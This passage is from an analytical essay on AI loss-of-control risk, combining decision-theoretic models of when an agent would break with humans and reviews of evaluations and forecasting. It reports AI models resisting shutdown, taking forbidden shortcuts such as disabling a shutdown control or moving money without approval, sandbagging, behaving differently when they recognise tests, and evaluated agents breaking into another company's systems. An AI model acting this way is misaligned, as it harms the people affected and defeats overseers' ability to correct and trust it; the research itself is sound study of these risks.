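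These tests are relevant to s for one kind of break, an escape onto other computers. They are also relevant to b, which an agent can lower by keeping copies on separate machines. The upward trend gives some reason to expect higher values of s in later models, but we can't infer from it how quickly models will improve at the last stages, or how much harder those stages are when people defend their systems.

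Uuk, Koivula and colleagues are more cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and asked whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they examined had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, and they stress that it isn't an estimate of probability.

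None of the 19 studies did well at establishing whether its findings would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues suggest this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, since responsible researchers can't let an agent try to escape for real. If so, people may never be able to measure s directly for a serious break, and will have to estimate it from the parts of the task they can test safely.

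### Running a business

In the model of resource acquisition, an agent spent some energy to gain more. The closest current test is Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. Each task is very simple, but the agent has to keep working over a long period, and its performance often deteriorates. Backlund and Petersson wanted to isolate long-term coherence, the ability to stay on course over time. They also note that the work involves acquiring capital and managing resources, abilities that could serve harmful ends as well as good ones.

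Such failures affect b as well as the agent's income, because an agent responsible for its own upkeep can ruin itself through its own mistakes. Suppose an agent's business has a 0.5% chance per day of failing irrecoverably. The agent will look reliable in a week-long test, over which its chance of ruin is 3.4%, but over a year that chance is 84%. While people supervise the agent, they can reset it after such a mistake, but nobody would reset it after a break.

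*AutoVend* (2026) describes several later benchmarks that extend the setting. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena, competing agents run one machine each. In other benchmarks, an agent runs an online shop or a supermarket. *AutoVend* examines how performance changes with the size of the operation and over time, and observes that final results alone show little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent might go bankrupt because it can't forecast demand, or because it can but doesn't do so.

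If newer agents make more money in these simulations, that would be evidence that they can gather resources by trade, which in the forest example corresponds to the agent's gain from buying the wood. The simulations don't measure the agent's chance of taking the wood from people who resist. Better trading skill by itself makes a break less attractive, since it raises the value of staying on good terms.

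### Doing without people

None of these tests measures θ, an AI's independence from humans. An agent that passed every stage of RepliBench would still be running on computers that people built, power and repair. Uuk and colleagues review eight properties that writers on loss of control consider important, including persuasion, deception and self-preservation, but they don't include running power stations, making chips or repairing machines without people. For these abilities, the argument still relies on judgements such as Neyer's view in 2022 that a self-repairing data centre was far off.

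The operators of a data centre could measure part of θ by keeping all staff out for a month and recording how much computing it still delivered. But a short trial would overstate the machines' independence, because they would still depend on earlier human work. If 1% of them failed each week and nothing replaced them, 96% would still be running after a month, 59% after a year, and eventually none. A better test would include the supply of spare parts, and then the factories that make them.

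This gap matters because Mohseni's condition for exchange depends on θ and not on κ, the AI's capability. The steepest trends are in software and cybersecurity measurements, which are closer to measures of κ than of θ. Anyone who infers from these trends that AI systems will soon have no use for people is using a trend in κ to predict θ.

### Unable or unwilling

A test of what an agent does can also mislead us about what it can do. Suppose an agent takes some forbidden action in 5% of its test runs. It may be able to take the action every time but seldom choose to, or it may attempt it every time and usually fail. The observed rate is the product

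(chance that it tries) × (chance that it succeeds if it tries),

and both cases give 5%. They lead to very different predictions for a more capable agent. If the next model always succeeds when it tries, the reluctant agent's successor will still act in 5% of runs, and the incompetent agent's successor in all of them.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to separate the two for goals that people give a model. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

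(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

It is hard to find out what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues gave models tasks with toy blocks that break down into smaller tasks. In one, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. They first had the model only estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. Then they ran 10,000 simulations to find how tall a tower the model would build if it estimated heights just as carefully in the full task and picked the best two blocks.

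The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15. If the simulation predicts 17 centimetres and the model's real towers average 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5. The model falls short of a perfect tower partly because it lacks the ability to build one and partly because it didn't use all the ability it had.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with 30 runs on each task and sub-task. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially where they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring a block's height was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building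 a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

The models came out in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to reflect something fairly stable about each model. It is evidence about our parameters n (the effort an agent puts into search) and β (how strongly it favours better plans). It suggests we shouldn't estimate them from a model's best performance on isolated problems.

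The method has limits that matter for more capable agents. It assumes a model gives its full effort on the small tasks. A model that deliberately underperformed on those too would get a low prediction, match it, and score 1. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can underperform on purpose when told to, but found no sign of unprompted attempts in more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how models pursue a goal stated in the prompt. A model that skimps on measurements may be pursuing another goal learned in training, such as keeping its answers short. They also left out the reasoning models of the time, which often made up the results of their own actions.

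### Experiments on shutdown

The most direct evidence about disposition comes from experiments in which a model can avoid shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that in Palisade's 2026 paper, the three most capable of thirteen models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

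Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment on the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version of the instructions.

| What the user told the model beforehand | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
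| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |

The researchers counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, even looking at the files, so the 93% in the first row is not a rate of sabotage. The model always complied when the shutdown came only after it had finished its problems. The researchers concluded that the model resisted because its instructions didn't make clear which of two conflicting orders took priority. The version that raised compliance to 100% also explained how to comply, which may account for part of the last improvement.

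A commenter on the post objected that instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, since the model tried to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finishing its task. In the commenter's view, an explicit order outweighed that reasoning, but people can't write an order against every harmful means that a cleverer system might find useful. One of the researchers replied that the results show only a narrow form of the tendency, in which a model avoids shutdown because of its current task, and not a general habit of self-preservation instilled by training. The commenter answered that an agent that reasons this way about enough tasks will avoid shutdown in general, even without a separate habit.

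I think the commenter is right about the theory, since none of the formal models in the earlier sections relies on a survival instinct. But the researchers are right that the experiment doesn't measure how strong the tendency is once instructions are clear. It does inform the Comparison premise, by showing that a clear order outweighed finishing some maths problems for the AI models tested. It can't show whether the order would still outweigh a much larger gain.

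Thorstad draws a similar lesson from Palisade's results. Clear instructions reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. The strongest wording reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%. He adds that nothing in the task could have caused serious harm, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied incentives as well as instructions. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or moving another team's money without approval. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. The next table shows how the rate changed when the researchers altered one condition at a time.

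| Change | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the rule against it vague | +4.8 |
| Say that success is critical | 0.0 |
| Add existential stakes to that | −0.5 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless for the task | −7.6 |

Most of these results agree with the decision-theoretic models, in which a shortcut is more attractive when it is useful and when the honest alternative brings nothing. Higher stakes had no effect, but the researchers raised them only while the official procedure was available, and in those conditions the tested models completed 98.9% of their tasks. If both routes lead to success, making success more valuable gives no reason to prefer the forbidden one.

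The behaviour also varied greatly between models. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Each model had only 168 runs, so a model that never took the shortcut in these runs could still have a true rate of up to about 1.8%.

To predict how more capable agents will behave, we need to know whether strategic considerations influence models more as they improve. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, looked for this trend in 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. It varied six strategic factors, such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goals and people's, and six non-strategic factors, such as the date or irrelevant text. The two groups explained unsanctioned behaviour about equally well, and the strategic factors did not matter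 more in more capable models. The only fairly consistent change was that more capable models responded more to conflicts between goals.

Järviniemi and colleagues compare conditions because a raw rate of shutdown resistance has too many possible explanations. A model that interferes with a shutdown script may be acting to keep itself running, may be ready to interfere with any process that people set up, or may be reacting to a prompt that researchers adjusted until it misbehaved. The last problem affected their own study, since the first versions of their tests typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour. Their results count against the idea that more capable models are automatically more strategic, at least in the range they tested. They don't rule out a change at higher capability, where an agent could have far more to gain.

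### Models that recognise a test

All these results come from tests, and models may detect that they are being tested. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply at once, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the user had warned it beforehand, it failed to comply at once in far fewer runs, but 89% of those included this speculation. Gemini may have resisted partly because it treated the shutdown as a puzzle.

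An agent's ability to recognise tests can also hide its disposition. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in half of the situations it believes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, researchers will observe a rate of 5%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear remarks about being tested in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. The agent that waits for better odds before it breaks with humans poses the same problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that good behaviour becomes a weaker signal of alignment as systems become more capable.

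An agent that treats its situation as a test can still do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR concluded in an August 2026 report that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident provides evidence about s for a break-in against a real company, which simplified tests can't provide, but it is not evidence about whether agents could keep themselves running without people afterwards.

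## How to find the assumption on which a disagreement turns

People can agree about what happened at Hugging Face and still disagree about whether a more capable agent would try to break with humans permanently. To find out why, they can split the prediction into steps and each assign a probability to every step.

### A chain of six premises

Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for the claim that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

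| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power over people would bring them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems without a tendency to seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that have it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
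| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Two people who disagree about a product of probabilities should start with the premise where the ratio between their estimates is largest, because it changes the product most. Raising the second premise from 80% to 95% increases the result by less than a fifth, while raising the fifth from 40% to 80% doubles it. But the fifth premise combines several quantities from our models, including the chance that a break succeeds and how well the AI could do without people, so two people could both put it at 40% for opposite reasons.

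Carlsmith warns that such chains can mislead because people may not fully imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as more independent than they are. Take Existence, Discovery and Execution from our chain, and suppose that future agents are equally likely to be strong or weak. Each premise has a probability of 90% if they are strong and 10% if they are weak, so each is 50% likely on its own. Multiplying 50% three times gives 12.5%, but the correct answer is 36.5%, because strong agents tend to make all three true together. Someone who updated properly would put the second premise at 82% given the first, and the third at 89% given the first two.

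The number of premises can also affect the result. Someone who never assigns a premise more than 90% can't get more than 35% from a chain of ten, even if all ten are nearly certain. Carlsmith repeated his estimate with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he doubted that this removed the bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also points out that a short chain can hide how many things have to go wrong.

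Finally, the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to build one. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### Maps and organised disagreements

A chain cannot represent premises that affect one another in several ways. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned agent might behave well until other misaligned systems have disrupted civilisation enough to make seeking power worth the risk. In our terms, the first agent to break raises s for the others.

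A network can represent such links. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah into a map of the main hypotheses in debates about catastrophic AI risk. An arrow from one hypothesis to another means that learning about the first should change your probability for the second. For example, whether advanced AI consists of agents affects whether it will try to redesign itself, which affects how fast its capabilities might grow. The map helps people find cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their conclusions. Users have to supply the probabilities themselves, and software can then calculate the consequences. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, which describes an attempt to automate this kind of mapping, MTAIR included Carlsmith's argument in its software demonstration as the "inside view".

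The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find cruxes by bringing opponents together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 experts in the field who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, and two were experts. The participants read background material, debated, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

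| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end | Median hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 31 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 |

Even this small movement wasn't all due to the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either.

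The Forecasting Research Institute measured how much learning the answer to each question would be expected to change a person's estimate. A question has no value if neither answer would change the estimate. The institute's *adversarial-collab* data package gives the example of Eve, whose estimate stays at 3% whether or not a cyberattack kills or injures a hundred people. One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

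General cleverness did not explain the gap. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The institute found four main differences:

- how long AI would take to get far beyond human abilities in all relevant domains
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
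- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

Only the second is purely about the AI's goals. Some sceptics added that AI would need strong physical abilities to do such harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. This is a claim about independence, θ. Timing mattered too, since the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the institute asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the median was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

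Opponents in other fields also often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their adversaries. In about 34% of answers, scholars described a change of belief, in 24% they described none, and in 41% they said the matter was complicated. Some scholars said they had instead learned when each side's intuition holds.

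Later studies have tried to find better questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three skilled forecasters and turned their reasoning into small networks of questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much they would learn from the answers about the risk of human extinction. The average question due to resolve in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), from a workshop on the technical foundations of risk models, covers some kinds of loss of control. It aims to clarify the open questions and how they depend on one another, but not to answer them.

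So far, past accuracy gives little reason to choose one side over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from an earlier tournament, all resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Their underestimates are a reason to expect higher capabilities than either group forecast, but they are not evidence about what agents will do with those capabilities.

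*The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* criticizes such projects for listing cruxes without a model of the world that connects them. It rates the adversarial collaboration as the best of them, but still inadequate. A formula can provide some of what is missing, because it specifies how the answers combine.

### Two people who agree about cleverness

Suppose Ada expects an advanced agent to break with humans and Ben doesn't. They could look for the source of their disagreement as follows:

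1. They agree on which agent they mean, what it wants and what counts as a break.
2. Each writes down a value for every parameter.
3. They calculate what each set of values predicts.
4. They change one value at a time to see which changes reverse the prediction.
5. They work out the threshold at which it reverses and look for evidence about which side of the threshold is right.

The first step can remove a disagreement before any calculation. The 5% and the 20%, for example, are probabilities of different events. An AI takeover that was permanent but left billions of people alive and prosperous would probably be a catastrophe by Carlsmith's standard, but wouldn't be one in the adversarial collaboration, which counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

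"Misaligned" is just as ambiguous. Thorstad points out that a system is misaligned in the usual sense even if it only slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. He contrasts this with a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, and with one that values some achievable goal highly enough to outweigh that harm. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of conversations about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates definitional premises from factual, causal and moral ones for a similar reason.

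Ada and Ben are considering an agent that wants only its reward, r = 1 per step. They agree that γ = 0.99, h = 0.01 and C = 0, and that the agent is clever enough to succeed with probability s = 0.9. By the formula from the section on when breaking pays, complying is worth 50.25. Ada puts the breakdown risk b at 0, which makes breaking worth 89.1. Ben puts it at 0.02, which makes breaking worth 29.9. Their whole disagreement is about upkeep without humans, so arguing about the agent's cleverness would not resolve it.

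The next table starts from Ben's values and changes one parameter at a time.

| Change to Ben's values | Value of breaking | Value of complying | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 50.3 | Complies |
| s from 0.9 to 1 | 33.2 | 50.3 | Complies |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.999 | 42.9 | 91.0 | Complies |
| h from 0.01 to 0.03 | 29.9 | 25.2 | Breaks |
| b from 0.02 to 0.005 | 59.6 | 50.3 | Breaks |

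More frequent shutdowns or better upkeep would change Ben's prediction, but even certain success would not. With the other values fixed, the prediction reverses at b = 0.78%, so Ada and Ben don't need to agree on an exact figure for b. If a step is a week, they need to know whether the agent would keep running without people for more than about two and a half years on average.

They can also work out how long a trial of a data centre without staff would have to last to be informative. On Ada's value, the centre is certain to survive, while on Ben's it has a 92% chance of surviving four weeks and a 35% chance of surviving a year. A successful month should therefore hardly change their views, but a successful year should bring Ben's view much closer to Ada's.

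Ada might reply, as Hobson did to Neyer, that a sufficiently clever agent would learn to do its own upkeep. To support this claim, she would need evidence about repairs and supply chains, not a higher estimate of s.

### Changing two parameters together

Changing one value at a time can miss an important combination. Suppose a third person, Clara, puts s at 0.6 and b at 1%. Complying is still worth 50.3, and breaking is worth the following.

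| | b = 1% | b = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.6 | 29.8 | 49.6 |
| s = 0.95 | 47.3 | 78.5 |

Both changes together make breaking clearly better, but neither alone reverses Clara's prediction, so she might conclude that neither parameter matters much if she tests them separately. Both could plausibly occur together, because engineering skill could help an agent win a conflict and maintain itself afterwards. As in Carlsmith's chain, treating related quantities as independent can hide the most dangerous cases.

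The result also depends on whose assumptions we start from. Lowering s below 0.51 reverses the prediction if we start from Ada's, but no value of s reverses it if we start from Ben's. An argument about the agent's chance of success could therefore change Ada's mind but not Ben's.

Ben also has to distinguish his own uncertainty from the agent's. Suppose he comes to think that he and Ada are equally likely to be right about b. If he puts the average of their values, 0.01, into the formula, breaking is worth 44.8 and the agent complies. But if the agent shares his uncertainty, it should average what breaking is worth under each value of b, 89.1 and 29.9. That gives 59.5, so it breaks. If the agent instead knows the true value of b, Ben should think it equally likely to break or comply.

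### A different number or a different model

Ben can check whether he and Ada disagree about a parameter by asking what he would predict if b were zero. If he would then agree with her, better evidence about b could settle their disagreement. If he would still expect the agent to comply, he rejects something in the model itself, and no value of b or s can represent his objection. He may think that the agent would defer because it is unsure of its goal, that it would reach a settlement with people, or that it follows rules without planning towards outcomes, as Ngo suggested to Turner.

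Ada and Ben can sometimes turn such an objection into a new parameter. Let m be the probability that the agent chooses by comparing outcomes as the formula assumes, and suppose that it otherwise complies. If Ben puts m at 0.1, his probability of a break is at most 10%, even if he accepts all of Ada's other numbers. They should then study how trained agents make decisions instead of studying the data centre.

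Two people can also agree on every present value but disagree about what can change. Suppose Ada accepts that b is 0.02 today, but thinks it will fall to 0.005 after 50 steps in which people help the agent automate its upkeep. On her assumption, complying for 50 steps and then breaking is worth about 53.7, which is more than complying forever. Ben's formula correctly ruled out breaking immediately, but it didn't include the option of breaking later. Thorstad used the Dreamland example to test the structure of a model in a similar way.

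The adversarial collaboration found a deeper version of this disagreement. The worried participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to forecast the future. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind the precedent of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Exchanging parameter values would not resolve these differences. However, the sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, so a measurement of b might influence people whom the formula does not persuade.

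### What modelling cannot settle

A model compares only the options that someone has put into it, so Ben's calculation doesn't cover a course of action that neither he nor Ada has thought of. They can calculate that the agent would choose such a course only if it were worth more than 50.25, about half the value of an endless, uninterrupted stream of rewards, but not how likely it is that one exists. Carlsmith has a related doubt about his own argument. He suspects that specific visions of the future like his are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered.

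Numbers can also look more precise than the evidence behind them. When Carlsmith entered low and high estimates for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He still prefers stating numbers to writing "significant risk", because numbers make it easier for people to see where they disagree. That is a good reason to write the numbers down, but not to rely on the total. When there is little evidence, a threshold is more useful than a point estimate. Ben has no measurement that supports 2%, but he may be able to argue that b is above 0.78%.

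Social influence can affect the estimates too. Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for worrying about it. In the adversarial collaboration, whether a participant's peers would change their minds was a highly informative crux for both groups. The institute thinks this is probably because people expect trusted peers to have learned something new, but it doesn't rule out conformity.

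A modeller can also choose a model because it gives the conclusion they want. Setting s to 1 and b to 0 favours a break, while a small γ favours compliance. A modeller can also lower the total by splitting a premise into several and giving each a cautious value, or raise it by merging premises. Two safeguards are to agree on the model before filling in the values, and to check whether values that both sides find plausible could produce the opposite answer. Ada and Ben's formula passes the second test, since it predicts a break with her values and compliance with his.

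Thorstad, like Gallow, thinks that no worrying conclusion about power-seeking follows without substantive assumptions about artificial agents, and he argues that many writers have thought the case needs few of them. The missing assumptions may concern how a system is built, how well it learns values and what it encounters in training. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence against assuming that an advanced system would take a badly stated goal literally, but a model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

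Thorstad is right that strong conclusions need substantive assumptions. The formula predicts nothing until someone supplies s, b, h, C and γ. Simple models are usually defended on the grounds that they show which assumptions matter, and this one does. Ben learned from it that he could concede certain success without changing his prediction. But a model can rank only the assumptions it contains. Ada and Ben could vary all five parameters without asking how the agent interprets its instructions, because they had settled in the first step what it wanted.
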